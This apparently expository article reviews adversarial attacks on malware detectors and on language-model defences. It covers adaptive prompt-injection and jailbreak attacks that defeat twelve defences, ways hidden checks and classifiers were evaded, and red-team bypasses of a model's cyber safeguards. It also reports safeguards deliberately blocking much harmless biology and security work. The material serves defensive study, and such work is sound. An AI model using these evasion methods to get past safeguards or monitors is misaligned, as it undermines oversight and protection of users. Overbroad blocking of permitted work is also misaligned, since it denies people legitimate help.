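In principle, adversarial training can be applied directly to malware detectors, with real program edits in place of pixel changes. The difficulty is the time needed to produce the training attacks. The Android experiment had about 11,600 malicious apps in its training set. At 100 seconds each, altering all of them once, one after another, would take 13 days, and the defender would have to repeat the work as the detector changed. Training on altered features is far quicker, but many of those features may not match any program that could exist.

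Nasr and colleagues, most of them at Google, tried adversarial training on Magika, a neural network that identifies a file's type. Gmail uses Magika to send each attachment to a suitable malware scanner, so an attacker who disguises a file's type can get it sent to the wrong scanner. Without a defence, changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of files across seven common formats, and the files stayed valid. The researchers also got one malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, but this took further changes that might stop some recipients' computers from opening it.

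Training against attacks that change up to 10 bytes lowered Magika's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, which means it would misidentify 20,000 more files in every million. Training against 15-byte attacks lowered accuracy below 90%. In both cases, nearly every attack succeeded once it changed more bytes than the training had allowed for. These results may slightly understate how well adversarial training works, because the team computed the attacks against the public version of Magika and not against the network being trained. Mądry's experiments on images had already shown that training on attacks computed against a different network gives weak protection.

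Google instead deployed a defence that uses a secret key. It scrambles the bytes with one round of AES, a standard cipher, before passing them to the network. Attackers may know the design and train their own copies, but they don't have the key. With 512 copies and 50 changed bytes, they got Magika to misidentify only 20% of files. The scrambling took less than a microsecond per file.

This defense follows Kerckhoffs's rule, but it is less secure than real encryption. AES normally uses at least ten rounds, but the team used one because more rounds destroyed the patterns the network needs. An attacker who can query the deployed system directly does better than one who relies on copies, and an attacker with the key could still succeed.

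### Robustness scores that depend on the attack

Many security products use decision trees instead of neural networks. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026), a tree-based detector of phishing addresses had an average accuracy of 0.98 over a range of attack strengths when the attack estimated gradients, but only 0.36 when the attack searched at random. A tree's output stays constant over regions of its input and then jumps, so the estimated gradient is usually zero. This is gradient masking, which also made many image defences look robust, though here it is a side effect of using trees.

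The same study used adversarial training on a small neural network, which raised average accuracy under attack by 0.08 to 0.12 and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2–4%. These figures are of little use to a defender against real phishing, because the attacks produced feature values that no real web address could have. The attacks could shift each feature by at most 0.3 standard deviations, but the study describes the phishing features as having only two or three possible values, which means neighbouring values are at least one standard deviation apart.

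### Whether researchers have studied the wrong attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security problem. They asked what a real attacker has to preserve. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but the viewers are on the attacker's side and don't mind obvious cropping. A malware author has to preserve only what the program does. They asked researchers who study a particular limit on attackers for security reasons to name at least one realistic case where it applies.

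*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and that defenders deal with the most likely threats first. It quotes a public Twitter discussion in which the head of AI at Sophos, an antivirus company, wrote that the expensive part was engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark, not computing an adversarial example. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 63% concerned computer vision. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues added that only three of the papers gave a cost in money, and that none counted the attacker's own labour.

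The Cylance case supports them on method. Skylight had full access to the network but computed no gradients, because taking the product apart and guessing well was enough. But the case also counts against a claim that often goes with the objection, that real attackers have no white-box access to deployed models. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, makes this claim. It may be true of a detector hidden inside a company's network, but Cylance shipped its model to customers, and Gmail used the same Magika parameters that Google had published.

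The evidence that real attackers don't use gradients also has a gap. Apruzzese and colleagues found no attack that used them in a public database of AI failures. Their other evidence, the simple tricks that phishers used, came only from pages that a commercial detector had been unsure about. An attack that convinced the detector a page was harmless would not have been in that sample. Skylight's altered files often scored around 900, and a detector that confident sends nothing to a human reviewer. In the slides, the answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)."

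Researchers who study small changes reasonably reply that resisting them is a minimal test. An attacker who can change anything can also change just 13 bytes, so a detector that fails when 13 bytes change is insecure under any realistic threat model. Nasr and colleagues likewise write that attackers do not need to keep the number of bytes small, but that success with so few shows how vulnerable the model is. Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that if no permitted change to a program's features can fool a detector, no real edit to the program can either, provided that the permitted changes include every feature change that real edits can cause.

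That condition limits what the test can show. A size limit on feature changes excludes most of what a malware author can do, so a detector that passes may still fail against a larger edit, as Sec-SVM did. Failing on impossible inputs, like the shifted phishing features, may pose no risk in practice. The test is therefore worth running on real files, where a failure is informative, though a pass means little. It is a poor target for training, because Sec-SVM and the adversarially trained Magika both lost accuracy on ordinary inputs to resist small changes, and larger changes still evaded them.

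The objectors have the better case on priorities. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) concludes that many threats don't justify building a robust model, because attacks are unlikely or because other protections work better, though it also identifies cases where robustness is necessary. After the Cylance bypass, CERT advised continuing to use signatures and rules alongside machine learning. But these priorities have to change as attacks become easier. Once Pierazzi and colleagues had built their tool, each new evasive app took a couple of minutes of computing and almost no skill, and AI agents can now do much of the work of building and tuning attack code.

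## Twelve language-model defences tested by adaptive attackers

Someone who attacks a language model only has to write text, whereas a malware author has to keep a program working. Designers have mostly tested defences for these models against fixed lists of known attacks. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere adapted their attacks to each of twelve defences, as earlier researchers had done for image defences. Their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Most of the twelve defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

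RPO and Circuit Breakers protect against jailbreaks, and the other ten defences protect against prompt injection. The twelve belong to four families.

| Family | How it is meant to work | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Extra text in the prompt tells the model what to obey | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Further training teaches the model to ignore or refuse them | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign |
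| Separate detectors | A second model reads the input or output and blocks what looks like an attack | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Hidden checks | The system runs a test that the attacker is assumed not to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON |

### AgentDojo

The team tested eight of the defences in the four simulated workplaces of *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024): an office with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. A user gives the agent a task, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and the agent carries it out with the tools of that workplace. The test software places the attacker's text in emails, files or web pages that the agent will read. The attacker has a separate goal, such as getting the agent to send a security code to a stranger.

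The first version of AgentDojo had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same workplace gave 629 test cases, and the collection has since grown to over 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see whether the email went out or the money moved. Debenedetti's group chose not to use a language model as the judge because injected text that takes over the agent might also take over the judge. AgentDojo measures the share of user tasks solved without an attack, the share solved correctly under attack, and the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves the goal.

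AgentDojo comes with a few ready-made attack texts. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that these were not enough and designed the software so that others could add adaptive attacks. Several designers of defences nevertheless cited results on the ready-made attacks as evidence that their defences worked.

### Four kinds of attacker

Nasr's team used four kinds of attacker. Each repeatedly proposes texts, scores how close they came to the goal, and revises the promising ones.

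Gradient-based attacks are the closest to PGD, but they work less well on text than on images because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but not a word. The attack instead has to calculate a direction as if words were continuous, then choose a real word nearby. The team used this method only against RPO.

In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model without safety training writes the attacks. It receives a description of the defence and the defended system's responses, and has five tries per session. After 32 sessions on the same target, training adjusts the attacking model to produce more attacks like those that scored well.

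The search attack uses two language models without training either. One rewrites the best earlier attempts, and the other scores the results from 1 to 10. The software keeps a varied pool of candidates so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early. The attack could send up to 800 queries per test case.

The fourth kind of attacker was human. More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. They could watch the agent's actions as it worked but did not know whether a defence was in place.

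### Fixed and adaptive attacks compared

The search attack ran on 80 AgentDojo cases. Both attack columns in this table give the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker achieved their goal, and the last column counts queries only for tasks where the search succeeded.

| Defence | Model | User tasks solved without attack | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
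| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
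| None | Llama-3.3 70B | 57% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign | Llama-3.3 70B, retrained | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The comparison between the two attack columns is not quite fair, because the fixed attack is a single template while the search had hundreds of tries, which alone could raise its success rate. In a smaller experiment, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, separated the effect of having more tries from the effect of learning from them. They gave a language model 15 attempts to manipulate another one. The attacker succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when it could see its earlier attempts and the responses to them, and in none of 36 when it couldn't. Most of the gain in that experiment therefore came from learning about the target.

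### Added instructions

Spotlighting puts markers around everything the agent's tools return and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result, so the last instruction the model reads is the user's. Both add almost no overhead, but neither reduced the search attack's success rate by much. Debenedetti's group had predicted in 2024 that sandwiching was "unlikely to withstand adaptive attacks".

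The added instruction is text in the same sequence as the injection, and nothing forces the model to give the instruction more weight. An attacker can write an injection that seems to be part of the user's task or to come from whoever runs the system.

An extra instruction can still block a particular kind of attack. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the model to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the share of contests the attacker won within 15 rounds fell from 41% to 26%. More than half of the improvement came from two scenarios where the attacker had forged an authoritative statement, such as a reviewer's revised score. In these, the attacker's wins fell from 13 and 10 out of 45 to none. In a scenario about keeping a password secret, the attacker won 18 of 45 contests with or without the paragraph. No wins in 45 contests is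 compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%, and an attacker limited to 15 rounds has far fewer attempts than one allowed 800 queries.

### Training on known attacks

Meta-SecAlign retrains a model to ignore instructions in material that comes from third parties. The surrounding software first labels each piece of text as a system message, a user message or untrusted input. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, then generate training examples automatically. They take an ordinary request with some data, for example a request for a recipe and the name of a dish, and insert an unrelated request into the data. For each such input $x$ there is a preferred answer $y_w$, which deals with the user's request, and a rejected answer $y_l$, which deals with the inserted one. Training lowers the loss

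$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad r(y) = \log \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)} .$$

Here $p(y)$ is the model's probability of answer $y$ given $x$, and $p_0(y)$ is the same probability before training, so $r(y)$ measures how much more likely training has made that answer. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the original model.

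The position of the inserted request in the training examples matters a lot. An earlier training method, SecAlign, always put it at the end of the data. Models then learned to ignore the last instruction, which for an agent is often the user's own. The Llama model retrained with insertions only at the end solved 15.5% of AgentDojo's user tasks. It solved 84.5% when Chen's group moved about half of the insertions to the beginning.

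Chen's group reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded in 1.9% of cases, down from 14.7% before the training. The search attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 96%. Chen's group had also reported that their own gradient-based attack succeeded 47.1% of the time on a different benchmark, and they now write that the model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks".

The other two defences in this family, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, did no better. StruQ was originally tested on whether an attacker could make the model print a fixed phrase in place of its answer, and the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded every time. The attack also scored 100% against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Nasr's team compares these results with adversarial training on images, which also failed when it relied on stored or weak attacks. Meta-SecAlign likewise trains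 on simple inserted requests that are fixed before training starts.

In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) confirmed the result with far fewer resources. They trained a small, 4-billion-parameter attacking model on 100 examples from a single dataset and used it to attack the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign. Across 13 benchmarks, fixed attacks succeeded on average in 4% to 7% of attempts, and the trained attacker in 87%. Given ten attempts per task, the trained attacker succeeded at least once in nearly every task.

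Yin's group also showed how easily an adaptive test can make a defence look stronger than it is. When trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method, the same attacking model succeeded in only 5% of attempts. Almost all its early attempts had failed, so it had little to learn from and soon produced nearly the same text every time. The researchers changed the training to keep the attempts varied and to give rare successes more weight, which raised the success rate to 87%. A designer who had used only the standard method could have truthfully reported a 5% success rate under an adaptive attack.

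### Separate detectors

A detector is a second model, usually much smaller than the one it protects, trained to tell harmless text from known attacks. Detectors are popular with companies because they require no change to the main model. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are detectors. Model Armor is a Google product whose design is not public.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already defeated detectors in March 2025, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences on agents built from two small open models and gave the attacker white-box access. To defeat detectors, they searched for text that would both steer the agent and make the detector less likely to flag it, much as the 2017 attacks on image detectors had done. One trained detector flagged 61% of ordinary injections, but only 1% of adaptive ones against one agent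 and 10% against the other. Adaptive attacks succeeded against each of the eight defences in more than half of the test cases. A plain attack on the more resistant agent, with no defence, had succeeded in 9%.

Nasr's search attack produced readable text, and many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes. Such a note is suspicious only in relation to what the user asked for, so a detector that reads it in isolation can catch it only by flagging more harmless documents as well. AgentDojo's detector defence stops the agent as soon as it flags anything. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless documents and a task involves reading ten, it will stop about 40% of harmless tasks.

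PIGuard shows this trade-off most clearly. It was the most resistant of the four detectors, with the search attack succeeding in 71% of tasks, but it cut the share of user tasks that Gemini could solve from 74% to 39%. *InjecGuard* (2024), which introduced the detector under an earlier name, documented how often existing detectors flag harmless text and offered this one as a remedy. It also cautioned that its collection of harmless examples might not represent real inputs, and the collection does seem to differ from AgentDojo's emails and web pages. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in seven defences and detectors, including PIGuard. Those that kept the model useful were easy to break, and those that resisted attack blocked a lot of harmless material.

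### Checks the attacker is assumed not to know

Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key, followed by the text to be checked, and tells it to repeat the key and ignore the text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably hijacked it, and the system rejects the text. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a neutral request to summarise the tools' output. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, the user's request can't be the cause, so the tools' output must contain an injection.

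MELON stopped every fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Llama-3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded in 76% of tasks when the attacking model was given no information about the defence. When the team gave that model the MELON paper and code, it soon found injections that take effect in the real run and stay inactive in the second, and the success rate rose to 95%. Secrecy had therefore lowered the rate by only 19 points, and by Kerckhoffs's rule MELON should be judged by the higher figure.

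Data Sentinel's key is a proper secret because it can change each time, but an attacker who doesn't interfere with the key doesn't need to know it. In the test, the defended system had one task, such as judging whether a text was positive or negative, and the attacker wanted it to do another, such as spotting spam. The reinforcement-learning attack failed at first but improved quickly after a few partial successes. It eventually produced text that passed the check and redefined the task for the main model, which then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

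### People against automated search

The contestants and the search attack were both tested on the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. Each combination was beaten by at least one contestant, and the search succeeded on 69% of them. Nasr's team concludes that human testers remain necessary and recommends giving them full details of the defence.

The gap between 100% and 69% exaggerates the difference in skill. The human figure counts a success by anybody, and hundreds of people tried some of the challenges, whereas the search ran once on each. If 300 people each had an independent 2% chance, the probability that at least one would succeed is 99.8%. Only three contestants attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The evidence does show that people find attacks that a single automated search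 misses. Automated attackers also differ in which attacks they find. When Jain and colleagues pooled the successes of three attacking models, they had about twice as many distinct attacks as the best single model had found, from three times as many contests.

The contest also produced success rates per submission, which are much lower. On one task, 0.4% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning succeeded with MELON in place, compared with 11.1% without a defence. The defence made each attempt nearly 30 times less likely to work, a large gain if the attacker has only one try. On another task, the rate against the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard in place. A detector can hardly make a model easier to attack, so the rise is probably due to differences in who tried each version or how much they had already practised. Such differences could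 also account for part of MELON's apparent gain.

### Fixed test sets and automatic graders

A fixed set of attacks goes out of date in two ways. Designers look at the examples while they build a defence, or train on them, so a good score may mean only that the defence recognises those examples. Attacks also tend to work best on the model they were developed on. Jain's group saved the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed them. The inputs worked again in 67% of trials on the same model but in only 12% on other models. A tester who borrows attacks developed on a different model will therefore tend to see a low success rate, whether or not the defence is any good.

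For image classifiers, AutoAttack is a standard test that at least exposes many weak defences. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need*, note that no equivalent exists yet for jailbreaks. Nasr's team considers its own automated attacks less reliable than PGD is for images. The team believes a defence must survive these attacks to be called robust, but that surviving them is not sufficient evidence of robustness. It asks designers not to optimise defences specifically to pass them.

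Automated attacks also depend on an automatic grader, and an attacker that learns from its scores can learn to exploit it. In one version of the StruQ test, the attacking model could choose both the target phrase and the surrounding text. It learned to repeat a phrase many times so that the defended model would echo it. This scored highly but did not measure the defence, because language models tend to continue any repetition. Jailbreak tests are more vulnerable to this problem because their graders are usually language models or classifiers that judge whether an answer is harmful, and an attack can fool these too. The 100% figure against Circuit Breakers came from an attack whose score included HarmBench's own classifier, so it is less reliable than the AgentDojo figures, which come from ordinary code that checks what the agent did.

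The same caution applies to Yin's 87%, because a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether those attacks had succeeded. On AgentDojo, the same study's attacker succeeded against GPT-5-nano in 24% of attempts, or 52% after training on more varied tasks. AgentDojo is also harder for the attacker, which must get the agent to choose the right tool and fill in the right details, so the difference is probably only partly due to the grader.

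Even checks written in code make mistakes. The AgentDojo checks missed or misjudged some contestants' successes, and human judges had to settle the appeals. Jain's group reports that its checks can miss a secret that a model reveals while refusing to reveal it.

### Budgets, combinations and omissions

Nasr's team gave itself advantages that real attackers usually lack. Its search attack received the detector's confidence score after every try, while a criminal who plants an instruction in somebody's email usually learns at most whether it worked. The team argues that a test should "try as hard as possible to break the defense", because a failed attack is the only evidence of robustness that a test can provide. The search rarely needed all 800 of its queries and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. For every defence in the table, half of the successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro came within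 46 queries. An attacker who can open an account with the same product can rehearse that many times, as Skylight did with its copy of the Cylance detector. The contestants had no confidence scores and still produced hundreds of successful injections against the detectors.

The objection is stronger for GPT-5 Mini. With no added defence, the model resisted all the fixed attacks, but the search succeeded in 75% of tasks. The search succeeded in 47% of tasks with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr's team believes a larger budget would also defeat these combinations but did not test this.

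The study mostly tried defences one at a time, while security engineers would use several. Some of its results do cover pairs, because the team also ran the external defences on the retrained Meta-SecAlign model:

| External defence | Search success on Llama-3.3 70B | Search success on Meta-SecAlign | Median queries, Llama | Median queries, Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 61% | 64% | 45 | 93 |
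| Model Armor | 82% | 82% | 22 | 70 |
| MELON | 95% | 84% | 13 | 77 |

With 80 tasks per figure, an error of ten points either way is possible, so only the MELON result is even weak evidence that the second layer stopped more attacks. The second layer did at least double the number of queries. The team says its attacks also got past several detectors used together, but gives no figures. None of these experiments tested a system whose layers were designed to work together, like the classifiers Anthropic uses against misuse.

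The attack success rates for the twelve defences also can't be ranked, because they come from different benchmarks, with different attackers and different definitions of success, from printing a phrase to transferring a file. Nasr's team left out defences such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks would necessarily have failed in most of the chosen tasks. The team adds that such systems suit only some tasks.

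Nasr's team still sees a use for detectors as part of a larger defence, since they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks. The team's results only partly support this. PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks on Gemini but reduced the agent's usefulness by nearly half. PromptGuard barely affected usefulness but reduced the success of the fixed attack only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. None of the four detectors stopped most simple attacks with only a small loss of usefulness, at least at the settings the team used.

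### Newer models over fifteen rounds

The models in the 2025 study are now old. In 2026, Jain's group tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders. The 21 scenarios include protecting a password and assessing a paper without being misled by a forged review score. The defending model has no tools and no memory of earlier rounds, while the attacker retains its memory of them.

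| Defending model | Contests lost in the first round | Contests lost within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have found almost nothing. Results also varied widely between scenarios, which the averages don't show. In a follow-up with 60 contests per model, Opus gave away the password in 38, GPT-5.4 in 14 and Gemini in 12. Gemini accepted the forged score in 47, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none. A company that chose a model by its average could pick the weakest one for its intended use.

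These rates are much lower than those on AgentDojo, but newer models don't explain all of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested in both studies. The search attack defeated it on half of the AgentDojo tasks within 13 queries, while attackers in Jain's scenarios beat it in only a sixth of the contests within 15 rounds. The tasks and the attacker's skill evidently matter as much as the model.

In three scenarios, letting the defending model remember earlier rounds also cut the attacker's success from 57% to 31% of contests, presumably because repeated attempts at the same thing look suspicious. An attacker can avoid this by opening a new session for each try, so Jain's group gave the defender no memory of earlier rounds in the standard condition. The attacker's success rate was still rising when the contests ended at round 15, so an attacker given more rounds would have won more often.

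## Anthropic's layered misuse classifiers and their outside testers

Anthropic defends its Claude models against jailbreaks with classifiers, which are separate models that check for attacks. Off-the-shelf detectors of the same kind failed, but Anthropic trains its classifiers for a few dangerous subjects, pays outsiders to break them, and retrains them when someone succeeds. The attacker is the model's own user, who wants help with, for example, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests, because building a weapon takes many steps and a jailbreak that unlocks only one of them gains the attacker little.

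### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's researchers published the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025. They began with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. The rules allowed recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model then wrote many examples of allowed and blocked requests and answers. The researchers had these translated, reworded and recast in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the result. If the policy changes, the developer can edit the rules and generate new training data without waiting for real examples of misuse.

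One classifier reads the user's input. The other reads Claude's output and, after each token, estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. An attacker therefore has to get a disguised request past the first classifier and then get a usable answer that the second classifier scores as harmless.

This is probably an easier job than detecting prompt injections, because instructions for making a chemical weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them.

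The researchers tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. The attempts were not adapted to the defence, so the contests with human attackers are a better test of it.

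### Two contests in 2024 and 2025

The first contest used a stricter prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computation to be practical.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a version with far fewer refusals online for a week and invited the public to get past eight levels of questions. The 339 participants together spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

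Testers put similar amounts of effort into the two contests, but they broke only the system that was practical for everyday use. The questions and participants also differed, so the looser threshold may not fully explain the result. Still, designers who report that nobody broke their system during a bounty should also report how many harmless requests it refused during that time.

### A probe before the classifier

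The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), introduced a classifier that judges an answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer that looks harmless by itself may be harmful in context. Running this classifier on every exchange would take a lot of compute, so a screen that needs much less runs first, and the classifier runs only on some exchanges.

This screen is a probe of Claude's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes on the way to its next token. If $h$ is such a list, a linear probe computes

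$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) ,$$

where $\sigma$ again maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and training on labelled conversations sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Claude has to compute $h$ anyway, so the probe adds only one weighted sum. The expensive classifier then runs only on the exchanges that the probe flags. If a screen as costly as the 2025 one saw 5% of traffic, it would add about 1.2% to the computation instead of 23.7%.

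The paper reported that the layered system used one-fortieth of the computation needed to run the new classifier on all traffic, and that it refused 0.05% of real traffic. In 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would.

A probe may also be harder to fool than a classifier that reads text. An attacker can try to word a request so that a small classifier does not detect its meaning, but Claude has to interpret the request correctly to give a useful answer, and the activations that the probe reads will probably contain some trace of that meaning.

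Two stages in a row are not two layers of defence, however. The system blocks a harmful exchange only if both stages do their part:

$$P(\text{block}) = P(\text{probe flags}) \times P(\text{classifier blocks} \mid \text{probe flags}) .$$

If the probe flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the classifier blocks 95% of those, the system stops 93%, fewer than either stage would alone. This is because exchanges that the probe misses never reach the classifier. The benefit of using both stages is that fewer harmless exchanges are blocked. If the probe flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the classifier wrongly blocks 2% of those, the system blocks only one harmless exchange in 1,000.

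### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback

In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, for the general public, with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of vetted partners, with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both describes a screen against cyberattacks that follows the January design. A probe checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which uses the probe's result in deciding whether to block. Anthropic trained this second model on harmful exchanges, variations that imitate jailbreaks, and attacks from its own automated red-teamers, and gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, since these make large-scale abuse possible.

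Other new classifiers cover biology and chemistry, building leading AI models, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the app tells the user. Developers who connect their software directly to Fable get a refusal by default but can choose the fallback instead. A user whose harmless request is flagged in the apps therefore still gets an answer, though of somewhat lower quality.

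Anthropic announced that the classifiers diverted fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. That is much more than January's 0.05%, even allowing for the January figure not counting sessions. The main reason is the range of work Anthropic chose to block. It sorts cybersecurity work into four groups, from ransomware and other clearly criminal work to everyday debugging. The classifiers are supposed to block the first two groups, the second of which includes penetration testing, the authorised break-ins companies use to check their own security. They also block much of the third group, mostly harmless work such as scanning public systems, as a "safety margin".

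An average over all sessions also hides which users are most affected. At launch, Fable diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, so biologists couldn't use the new model for most of their professional questions, while most other people noticed nothing. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of diverted biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that two months later Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work in fields like virology and toxicology.

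Long tasks are harder to screen than single questions because their early steps may look innocent. In a test where nobody tried to evade the safeguards, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts at a benchmark that asks a model to build attacks on browser software, but only after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300.

### A hundred thousand attempts

The system card lists these attempts to break the cyber safeguards. Many of the testers attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with very similar safeguards, not Fable itself.

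| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two task-specific ones |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 | About five days on each of two approaches | One browser exploit, several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
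| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed |

Both successful attacks in the public bounty were on simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses, and both had to be reworked for the particular question. A hundred thousand attempts in 1,000 hours is one every 36 seconds, so most of them can't have involved much thought. Anthropic says participants could not connect their own software to the model, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and could not rewind a conversation after a block. Real attackers can connect their own software, and can imitate rewinding by starting the conversation again.

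The automated attacker, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safety training, could rewind, break a task into small pieces, and try again after each block. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its ordinary safeguards. It got Fable to complete only 5%. Because the attacker and the tasks were the same, this drop is the clearest evidence that the new classifiers improved on the old ones. Anthropic doesn't regard the remaining 5% as a serious weakness, because some of those tasks were simple and had harmless uses, but the same is true of some of the tasks that Fable blocked.

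One outside partner found that Fable complied with no harmful single-turn requests, with or without any of 30 published jailbreak techniques. Given the results on the twelve defences in the previous section, a perfect score against a fixed list of techniques is weak evidence of robustness.

The most worrying result came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. In about two more days they extended it to tasks where the model acts over many turns, and the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row. They could not get it to complete long tasks reliably, and were still working on the attack when Fable went on sale. The institute warned against using the time its testers took to measure the safeguards' strength,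 because they spent part of it adapting their methods to a new setting.

That was close to Anthropic's own expectation that the classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by the best experts. In security engineering terms, this is a modest work factor.

### The Amazon report and the repair

Three days after Fable went on sale, the US government applied export controls to it. Anthropic had to bar foreign nationals but could not immediately check nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

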